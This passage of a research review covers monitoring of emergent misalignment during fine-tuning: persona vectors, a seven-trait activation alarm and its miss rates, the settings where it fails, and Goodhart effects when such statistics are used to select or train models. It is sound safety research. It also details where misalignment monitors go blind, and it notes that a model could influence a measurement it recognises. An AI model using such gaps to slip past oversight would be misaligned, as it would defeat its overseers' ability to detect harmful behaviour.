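Adding the probe helps more when it explains more of the variation between questions. At step 800,000, the decoder's mean squared error was 0.105, 30% lower than the 0.150 for the fit to loss, which was little better than predicting the same score for every question. A team could therefore get about the same precision from 700 test questions with the probe as from 1,000 without it.

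## Monitoring alignment during fine-tuning

Researchers can test a monitor for emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after narrow fine-tuning) on dozens of runs that they did not use to build it. They can then count the harmful changes it misses and the false alarms it raises.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared. Nadaf (2026) concludes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models must have learned something other than the code itself, since the code was nearly identical in both cases.

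A model's measured rate of misalignment depends on the questions it is asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate depends on which model judges the answers and on the cut-off score, and that a loss of capability can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. A monitor calibrated to this rate will have the same problems.

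Frequent behavioural testing can already catch misalignment as it emerges during fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every 5 steps during 40-step runs. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the intended task before misalignment appeared, so a team could have stopped training in time and lost little task performance. To improve on this testing, an activation statistic would have to detect misalignment sooner or with less compute.

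### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed such a statistic in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that represents a character trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait, then to show its opposite, and subtract the average activations:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x).$$

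Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the responses with and without the trait, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $x$ at one layer. The original traits were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding the evil vector to a model's activations makes the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment.

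*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much the model then showed that trait. The paper's own experiments partly support this finding. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on increasingly wrong answers to mathematics problems raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 4% to over 60%. It also increased movement along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism.

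Persona vectors did worse at distinguishing two ways of teaching the same false fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had the model write training answers under one of two instructions, which they removed before fine-tuning. One told the model to assert the false fact without admitting it was false, while the other described a world in which the fact was true. For 11 of 12 facts, the second version caused less misalignment. But when they ran both sets of answers through the original model, the activations lay about equally far along every persona vector. This test screened the data before training, so it doesn't show whether measuring shifts along the vectors during training would have revealed the difference.

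Another activation statistic did track the differences between facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truthfulness probe to measure how much more strongly a fine-tuned model still represented the true fact than the false one. Among models told to assert the false fact, this margin correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. There is only one model per fact, and the 0.96 appears to exclude an exception, a fact about Pluto. With 12 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 would run from 0.35 to 0.93.

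Directions of this kind can also cause misalignment. Nadaf found a few directions that represent a reckless persona in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. But movement along these directions may still be an unreliable sign of misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), whether a 32-billion-parameter model's activations moved towards or away from the persona depended on how the model was fine-tuned. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small addition to the weights, moved them towards it, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 for the smallest addition. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved them away from it, with a cosine similarity of −0.10.

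### Seven traits and a calibrated alarm

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined several directions and tested the result as an alarm. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find the directions.** The seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that oppose it, and combined each with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors on each side, taken at the last token before the model answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction.
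2. **Measure the drift.** At each checkpoint, they ran 115 fixed prompts through the model and computed the mean movement of the activations along each direction since the start of fine-tuning.
3. **Calibrate the alarm.** For each model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

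The 115 prompts don't mention the traits. Most are ordinary technical, ethical, emotional or casual questions, and 15 are written to push the model to agree with the user. Nghiem and colleagues also divided the drift by the length of the starting model's average activation vector, because activation size varies about 80-fold between models.

To calibrate the alarm, they fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, with three random seeds each. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complies with harmful requests. They then tested the alarm on 36 further runs of the same models with three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences. These 36 runs all used LoRA and had 13 checkpoints each, for a total of 468 checkpoints.

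Nghiem and colleagues measured each checkpoint's true misalignment rate by asking it 72 questions, once each, and having GPT-4o judge the answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the rate was above 6%, which usually means at least five misaligned answers. When they replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 36 final checkpoints kept the same label.

### How it compared with simpler signals

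The alarm missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones:

| Input to the alarm | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one persona vector (evil) | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Drift along the most common direction of movement | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
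| Total drift in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Nghiem and colleagues resampled whole runs to obtain 95% confidence intervals of 0.4% to 3.6% for the alarm's miss rate and 0.4% to 4.4% for its false alarm rate.

The improvement over training loss is large. Training step was not among these baselines, but it would not have worked either, because the number-sequence runs lasted as long as the others and never became dangerous. In an average dangerous run, about nine of the 13 checkpoints were dangerous. An alarm that went off at the last nine checkpoints in every run would have been wrong 108 times in the 12 harmless runs alone, which is 43% of all safe checkpoints.

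The choice of directions also mattered. Monitoring seven random directions missed 44% of dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 37%. But a trait's name did not reliably indicate how useful its direction would be. Monitoring honesty alone missed only 2.8%, while monitoring harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed every dangerous checkpoint of the Llama model. The ranking of traits by usefulness in one model was almost unrelated to the ranking in another.

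Some of the competing methods were weaker than they could have been. The autoencoder had only 256 features and trained in a few seconds, and the persona vector used 20 prompts instead of 115. The choice of predictor also made a big difference. When Nghiem and colleagues switched the autoencoder features to gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, their AUROC rose to 0.975, but the alarm still missed 42% of dangerous checkpoints. Since the features ranked checkpoints well, the misses were mostly due to predicted rates that were too low. The predictor mattered for the seven traits as well. With a linear predictor, they missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false alarm rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.6% for gradient boosting, which had the higher AUROC on the calibration data.

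### How new the unseen runs were

The 36 runs cover 12 combinations of model and dataset, each trained with three seeds. All 24 dangerous runs used the two datasets of bad advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. All 12 harmless runs used the number sequences, so the false-alarm rate for harmless training was measured on only one dataset. The five false alarms all occurred among the 95 safe checkpoints of runs that later became dangerous, so one could also count them as early warnings.

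To find out how much the similarity between datasets helped, Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated the alarm without any advice data. They added the number sequences and a dataset about extreme sports to the calibration data, then tested the alarm on all three advice datasets. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints overall, but 32% for the Qwen model. When they also left out extreme sports, it missed 68%, including every dangerous checkpoint from three of the four models. The calibration data then contained at most three dangerous checkpoints for each of those three models. The alarm can therefore work on a new subject, but only if its calibration data includes enough examples of the same model becoming misaligned.

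### Harmless training also causes drift

Fine-tuning moves a model's activations even when the data is harmless, and different datasets often move them in the same direction. Across the calibration runs, one direction accounted for 79% of the variation in drift along the seven traits. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction but by different distances.

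Nghiem and colleagues therefore compared pairs of runs that differed only in the answers. They took prompts about extreme sports with answers that endorse recklessness, and had GPT-4o write safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on each set of answers with three seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

Training on the reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7% to 26%, and training on the careful ones led to rates below 1%. In the Llama model, however, the careful answers caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, so an alarm based only on the amount of drift could easily have confused the two. The seven-trait alarm, calibrated as before, predicted 21% as much misalignment for the careful answers as for the reckless ones. Across these runs, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. The six it missed had true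 misalignment rates between 6% and 8.3%, close to the threshold. Four of them were in the Qwen model, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

This is the best evidence that the alarm responds to harmful content and not just to fine-tuning. In the same runs, the linear predictor ranked every dangerous checkpoint of the Mistral model above every safe one (an AUROC of 1), but the threshold was so poorly placed that the alarm went off at all 45 safe checkpoints.

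### Detection without much warning

In the 24 dangerous runs of the main test, the alarm first went off before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the alarm to decide which checkpoints need a behavioural test, not as advance warning.

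Nadaf used the gradient at the first training step to measure how far that step would shift the model's preference from aligned to misaligned answers. Across groups of prompts, this measure had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the shift after up to 375 steps. But it mostly predicted how easily the preference moves on each prompt under either kind of training, whether on insecure code or on the harmless security-course version. The judged answers did not separate the two kinds of training in this model, with 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the security-course version.

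If the alarm mostly detects misalignment that is already measurable, its advantage over a behavioural test is that it takes less computation. Each reading takes 115 forward passes, whereas the full test generates and judges 72 answers. Calibration, however, took 12 fine-tuning runs and 156 behavioural tests for each model. A team would have to monitor at least 12 more runs of the same length before it saved any tests overall, and somewhat more because it still has to test the checkpoints the alarm flags.

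A shorter behavioural test would need no calibration. Suppose a team scored 18 answers per checkpoint and raised an alarm whenever two or more were misaligned. The team would catch a model that gave 20% misaligned answers 90% of the time, and would flag a model that gave 1.4% only 3% of the time. But it would catch a model that gave 8% only 43% of the time, so activation statistics have most to offer when misalignment is mild. The team could also use Nadaf's measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to prewritten aligned and misaligned answers. Like the trait alarm, this measure needs only forward passes. Nghiem and colleagues didn't compare their alarm with either kind of test.

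### When the calibration no longer fits

Nghiem and colleagues also applied the alarm in situations that differed from those in its calibration:

| What changed | Missed | False alarms | After adjustment: missed, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, with an alarm calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% | 16.4%, 0% (recalibrated on Qwen 14B) |
| Phi-4 14B, with the same kind of alarm | 0% | 7.4% | 0%, 5.9% (recalibrated on Phi-4) |
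| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9%, 2.6% (threshold chosen with hindsight) |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% | No reliable setting |

For Qwen 14B, the alarm missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, though it usually predicted higher rates for them than for safe ones (AUROC 0.83). A team using it without recalibrating would have seen no alarms and might have concluded that the run was safe. Nothing known beforehand explains why the alarm worked on Phi-4, which comes from a different model family, but failed on Qwen 14B, even though the calibration included a smaller model from the Qwen family.

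Most of the drift occurred within the first 10 steps under full fine-tuning and within about the first 60 under LoRA. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the instructions used to find the trait directions, the share of misses rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the AUROC hardly changed.

Longer training caused false alarms. In runs of 626 steps on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on drift along the most common direction flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding the training step as an input, and a long harmless run to the calibration data, removed nearly all of these false alarms, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a comparable harmful run. The same changes did not work reliably with the seven traits. In one version, 95% of the Llama model's harmless checkpoints still set off the alarm.

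The failure on models that start out misaligned is more basic, because the alarm measures movement from the starting checkpoint. Drift is zero there even if the model is already dangerous. Recalibration did not solve this. At the usual 6% threshold, the recalibrated alarm would have gone off constantly. With the threshold at 22%, it missed 21% of the checkpoints above that rate and flagged 10% of those below it. A team therefore has to test the starting model's behaviour before relying on such an alarm.

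### What a harmfulness direction represents

A direction can separate harmful from harmless text without representing harmfulness. In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they computed a separate direction for each of seven categories, such as violence and privacy violations, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

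The directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 on new prompts near initialisation. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts by vocabulary alone. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. In a stricter test, the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure. The AUROC was then 0.5 to 0.7 for the untrained model and rose during training. Anyone who proposes a probe as a monitor can run the same check on an untrained model.

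When used for steering, however, directions from the earliest checkpoints could not reliably control the finished model, while those from about step 100,000 onwards modestly steered it in the expected way. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in pretraining could already steer the finished model. The two studies used different traits and ways of finding the directions, so it's hard to say how early directions generally become useful.

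Pushing OLMo's activations along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse more requests, in some cases almost all of them. The direction therefore seems to represent the harmfulness of a request more than a willingness to do harm. If fine-tuning moved a model's activations in this direction, the model might have become more cautious.

Nghiem and colleagues use the same 115 prompts at every checkpoint, so vocabulary can't explain the drift. But the trait directions come from instructions with different wording, and may partly represent that wording.

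### What activations add to behavioural measurements

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measures what activations add to a behavioural test, using 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 models. Each of the 240 main test items describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The researchers inserted an answer that called the action wrong or acceptable, then had a user disagree or ask "Are you sure?". They compared how often the model changed its verdict after these replies with how often it did so after a neutral remark.

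Most models already gave in to users before post-training, which could strengthen or weaken the tendency. Post-training also mostly determined which questions the finished model gave in on. Two models with similar average sycophancy could therefore have quite different weaknesses, which a single sycophancy score would not show.

Huang and Cai tried to predict these weaknesses from an earlier checkpoint or a related model. They began with its answers under no pressure, added its measured behaviour under pressure, and finally added its activations. The contribution of the activations is

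$$D=\frac{E(\text{all behaviour})-E(\text{all behaviour and activations})}{E(\text{answers under no pressure})},$$

where $E$ is the squared prediction error on held-out questions. A value of 0.1 means that the activations removed a further tenth of the error that remained after using only the answers under no pressure.

The largest gain from adding activations was 0.26, when predicting a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model from a sibling that shared its base model. Activations from the base models added 0.07 to 0.18. The finished model's own checkpoint after preference optimisation was a much better basis for prediction, but its activations added at most 0.02 because its behaviour alone already predicted nearly everything. In most comparisons, activations from a more distant model could not make up for the lack of behavioural tests on this checkpoint.

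Activations helped most when the available behavioural measurements came from a less closely related model. Activations from unrelated models also gave gains of up to about 0.11, so part of the gain was not specific to the model's own family. The analysis of activations covers only five finished models built from three base models, and it predicts which questions are weak points but not when sycophancy will appear.

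### Test models and naturally trained ones

Nearly all the misaligned models in these studies came from fine-tuning on narrow datasets made for the purpose. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way researchers make such test models affects how easy they are to interpret. They trained 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The models learned their quirks from example conversations, documents or preference data. In the most realistic version, they changed part of the data used in a model's original post-training, so the quirk developed along with the model's other behaviour.

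Researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points. Four methods of reading activations still gave very different results depending on how a model had acquired its quirk. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret. Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it or was instructed to show it. In one method, a language model answers questions about another model's activations. Its success rate was 41% for the directly trained models and 16% for those that had learned by imitation.

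These methods look for an unknown quirk, which is harder than detecting a known kind of misalignment, so the percentages can't be compared with the miss rates of an alarm. The models also had only about a billion parameters. But most of the tests measured the difference from an original model, as the trait alarm does, and these differences were not equally readable even when the models behaved alike. The 1.8% miss rate comes entirely from supervised fine-tuning on narrow datasets. Nobody has shown that an alarm calibrated on such runs would detect the same amount of misalignment if it developed during ordinary post-training.

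## What happens when the statistic is used to choose or train models

In most of the studies so far, researchers computed a statistic without acting on it. A team may instead use it to decide when to stop a run, which checkpoint to keep or what learning rate to use. The team then favours models with a good value of the statistic, whatever produced that value, and the value may no longer indicate what it did before. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people rely on them for control.

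### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this can happen.

Every imperfect measure has a regressional effect, which comes from noise. If a statistic equals capability plus a random error, the model with the highest value probably has high capability, but its error is probably also positive.

An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches values at which the usual relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

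A causal effect requires an intervention. A teacher who alters the grades raises the class average, but the students have learned nothing.

An adversarial effect requires someone else with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, for example, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

The uses of an activation statistic differ in how much pressure they put on it, and so in which effects to expect:

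| Use | What the team changes | Likely effects |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Nothing | None |
| Stopping a run | When one run ends | Regressional, sometimes extremal |
| Choosing among checkpoints or models | Which one survives | Regressional, and extremal with many candidates |
| Choosing data or settings | The causes of the statistic | Causal as well |
| Adding the statistic to the training objective | Every weight, at every step | Causal and extremal, much more strongly |

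Using the statistic to decide when to stop a run is mild because neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that there are few real alternatives. Training on the statistic is the most severe use, because the software calculates how each weight affects it and adjusts all the weights in the favourable direction, thousands of times. Any use beyond reading the statistic could have adversarial effects if someone has an interest in the result, such as a developer whose release depends on it. These effects could also arise if a model could recognise the measurement and had a reason to influence it.

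### The best of twenty

The mildest case is a choice among finished models. Suppose a team has 20 models and keeps the one with the highest statistic. The statistic and capability are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and both are in standard deviations from the average. The highest of 20 independent normal values is 1.87 on average, so the expected capability of the chosen model is

$$0.5\times1.87\approx0.93.$$

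Here, a model chosen at random would score 0 on average, and one chosen by capability itself would score 1.87. Choosing by the statistic achieves half of that gain. But the statistic makes the chosen model look twice as capable as it is, and about 15% of the time that model is worse than the average candidate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula for this shrinkage. If the measure is capability $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero, then

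$$\mathbb E[X\mid X+Z=m]=m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 means that the noise has three times the variance of capability, so the expected capability is a quarter of the measured value. In the example, capability has a standard deviation of 1 and the statistic has a standard deviation of 2. The winner's 1.87 standard deviations therefore equal 3.73 units, and a quarter of that is again 0.93.

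A team that knows the correlation can make this correction in advance. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional effects the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes". In practice the team can only estimate the correlation, often from a handful of models, and the correction is no more accurate than that estimate.

Under these assumptions, choosing from more candidates never makes the outcome worse. With 1,000 candidates instead of 20, the winner would be more capable, averaging 1.62 on capability and 3.24 on the statistic. The statistic would also overstate its capability by more, 1.62 instead of 0.93.

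### A weaker monitor among the survivors

Selection also makes the statistic less useful afterwards, because the remaining models have similar values. Suppose the correlation with capability is 0.7 among all candidates. The statistic then accounts for 0.49 of the variance in capability, and other causes account for 0.51. If selection halves the spread of the statistic, its contribution falls to a quarter of 0.49, about 0.12, while the other causes still contribute 0.51. The correlation among the survivors is

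$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1225}{0.1225+0.51}}\approx0.44.$$

Statisticians call this range restriction. Keeping only the top quarter of the candidates halves the spread of the statistic. If two models were drawn from the full set, the one with the higher value would be the better model about 75% of the time, but for two of the models kept, the figure would be less than 65%. Choosing checkpoints by effective rank therefore makes effective rank a weaker monitor of those checkpoints, even though the models' internals have not changed.

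Developers usually release only their better models, so a correlation measured among released models may understate how well the statistic would rank all the models they trained.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each on how well a language model could describe its features and how well those features worked for steering a model's answers. The two scores had a Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.30. When the researchers kept only the features that changed next-token predictions most, the relationship disappeared. Range restriction may be part of the reason, but the researchers selected features by a third quantity, not by either score, and the second analysis seems to have compared interpretability with the gain from selection instead of the steering score.

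### Moving the statistic without the capability

The normal model assumes that a high statistic always comes partly from capability, but some changes raise the statistic alone. In the 108-model study by Kulkarni and colleagues, larger batches reliably raised the effective rank of the unembedding weights, even when they made the loss worse. Many of the poor models with high rank had trained on little text in large batches. A team that chose its batch size by rank would pick the largest available. The effect here is causal because changing the batch size directly affects the rank.

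Effective rank can change without any change in what a model can do. For example, activations with singular values 3 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.75. Stretching the weaker direction threefold raises the effective rank to 2, but if the next layer is linear and shrinks that direction threefold, every output stays the same. In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) make the general point that a linear map can give activations almost any spectrum, and add that even a random network can have a high effective rank.

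Such cases can turn selection from helpful to useless, even if they are rare. Suppose the correlation is again 0.5, but 1% of training runs have a fault that sends the statistic to its maximum whatever the capability. If any candidate has the fault, it wins, and its capability is average. The expected capability of the winner is then:

| Number of candidates | No faulty runs | 1% faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
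| 5 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 1.52 | 0.01 |

With 500 candidates, at least one is almost certain to be faulty, so choosing by the statistic would be no better than choosing at random. If the fault also lowered capability by one standard deviation, the chosen candidate would be about one standard deviation below average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the useless outcome a weak Goodhart's law and the harmful outcome a strong one. It proves that the result depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount (the tails of the discrepancy). An ordinary correlation is a poor guide to how often this happens. In the example, 82% of studies of 20 models would contain no faulty run.

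### RankMe as a way to choose settings

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) first proposed the statistic for choosing settings for self-supervised image models, not for monitoring language models. The image models learn without labels, typically by giving similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. Their loss is a poor guide to their quality, and a team without labelled pictures has no test to run.

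Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models with five methods. They judged each model by how accurately a simple classifier, trained on its activations, named the object in a picture. They chose each setting by varying it alone and taking the value that gave the highest rank. Over nine such choices, the selected models were on average about 0.3 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet photographs than models chosen using labels. Alpha-ReQ, which uses the same activations, fell more than 5 points short on four of the nine. Its worst choice was a learning rate that gave 36.2% accuracy, when the best gave 59.7%.

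Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise comparing only runs of the same method. A few models reached the maximum possible rank without performing well. Choosing the highest rank worked partly because people who understood the method knew when to overrule that rule. In one experiment, Garrido and colleagues set a ceiling on the rank because the network's design made values above 2,048 unrealistic.

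Thilak and colleagues tested RankMe on I-JEPA, a newer method in which a model predicts the activations for hidden parts of a picture. In a search that varied one setting at a time, the best model reached 70.6%, while the model selected using RankMe reached 56.8%. When they computed RankMe on pictures altered as they were during training, the selected model reached 67.9%.

They also proposed a replacement. LiDAR treats each original picture as a class and its altered copies as members of that class. It computes the effective rank of

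$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_b$ describes how the averages of different pictures differ, and $\Sigma_w$ describes how copies of one picture differ. A direction raises LiDAR only if it separates pictures from one another by more than it separates copies of the same picture. This removes some of the variation that RankMe counts although it is useless for the task.

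Thilak and colleagues then drew 20 combinations of settings at random. I-JEPA trains two linked networks, a student and a teacher, and they computed LiDAR on both:

| Method of choice | Kendall's $\tau$ with accuracy | Accuracy of chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.83 | 53.4% |
| RankMe on altered pictures (student) | 0.90 | 53.4% |
| LiDAR (student) | 0.84 | 61.2% |
| LiDAR (teacher) | 0.86 | 66.9% |
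| Labels | 1 | 69.0% |

Selecting by the statistic with the strongest correlation tied for the worst choice. In a jointly normal population, a $\tau$ of 0.90 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.99, and selection would recover nearly all of the possible gain. Here, selection fell more than 15 points short because the relationship did not hold among the highest-ranked candidates. The comparison included checkpoints as well as finished models, so part of the high correlation may come from improvement during training.

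RankMe was also a poor signal for when to stop training. In I-JEPA the rank rose early and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026), the largest recent test, found even less favourable results. It compared seven such statistics on 260 image models. Across six datasets, RankMe's rank correlation with the accuracy of a linear classifier ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. On satellite images the correlation was 0.42, but dividing RankMe by the length of the activation vector to adjust for model size changed it to −0.55.

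This task was harder than the original. The 260 models came from many methods and architectures, which Garrido and colleagues had warned against mixing. Arputharaj and colleagues also had to use a different layer, because developers usually discard the one RankMe was designed for. But someone choosing among public models faces the same conditions. The most reliable statistic estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Its correlations ranged from −0.76 to −0.18, so it too was nearly uninformative on some datasets.

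In speech models, rank looks more useful for monitoring training than for making choices such as which layer to use. Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, found that rank correlated with performance within a given layer but did not reliably identify the best layer for a task. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) notes that earlier work on a speech version of RankMe had not reported how well the pretraining loss predicted the same results. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether rank was the better predictor.

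### Measured curves from reward models

Researchers have measured the effects of increasing optimization pressure in much more detail for reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers train language models to produce answers that it scores highly. Because it is an imperfect copy of human judgement, too much of this training can make the answers worse even as their scores rise.

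Gao and colleagues measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people, so that they didn't have to collect human judgements at every step. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the small ones in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, whereas reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

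They measured pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised distribution of answers. KL divergence is a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The average gold score, relative to the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. For best-of-$n$, $d^2=\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so choosing from 20 answers gives $d\approx1.4$ and choosing from 60,000 gives $d\approx3.2$. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, then used it successfully to predict the results up to 60,000.

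They link $\alpha$ mainly to regressional effects and $\beta$ to extremal ones. Simple noise like that in the best-of-twenty example could slow the gains but never reverse them, so the decline must have another cause. The most likely cause is that optimised answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra words have stopped helping.

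Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model acted like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, so the decline does not require a separate reward model.

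Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

Two things limit the gain: an optimiser that stays close to its starting point can't improve much, and the comparisons can't identify a good answer that isn't among the answers compared. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation pressure brings no reliable gain and risks a loss.

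Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. When the comparisons contained no noise, the peak gain closely fitted the square root of $\ln M$ ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99), although plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The square-root formula alone implies that 500 times as much data increases the peak gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy comparisons to choose the best of a set of normal draws, which is close to the best-of-twenty example.

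The analogy with activation statistics holds best when the statistic is used to select models. In both cases a team scores candidates with an imperfect measure and keeps the winner, so it is reasonable to expect the gain to rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. The numbers don't apply to activation statistics, though, because a team chooses among dozens of training runs rather than thousands of answers, and effective rank wasn't trained to predict capability.

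The analogy is weaker when the statistic is used to train the model. Gao and colleagues' reward models stayed fixed while the language model changed, so training could raise the score only by changing the language model's answers. An activation statistic comes from inside the model being trained, so training can raise it by changing the activations while the answers stay the same. This is a reason to expect the decline to begin sooner.

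### Internal signals in the training objective

Image researchers have trained on activation statistics for years. VICReg, one of the methods in both the RankMe and LiDAR studies, includes a loss term that discourages different dimensions of the activations from carrying the same information. The term is meant to keep the activations from collapsing into a few dimensions, so it acts on the quantity that RankMe measures. Thilak and colleagues found that RankMe's rank correlation with accuracy across VICReg models fell from 0.61 after 20 passes through the data to 0.32 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.70 to 0.92. The loss term may be why RankMe's correlation fell, but showing this would require a comparison with VICReg trained without it.

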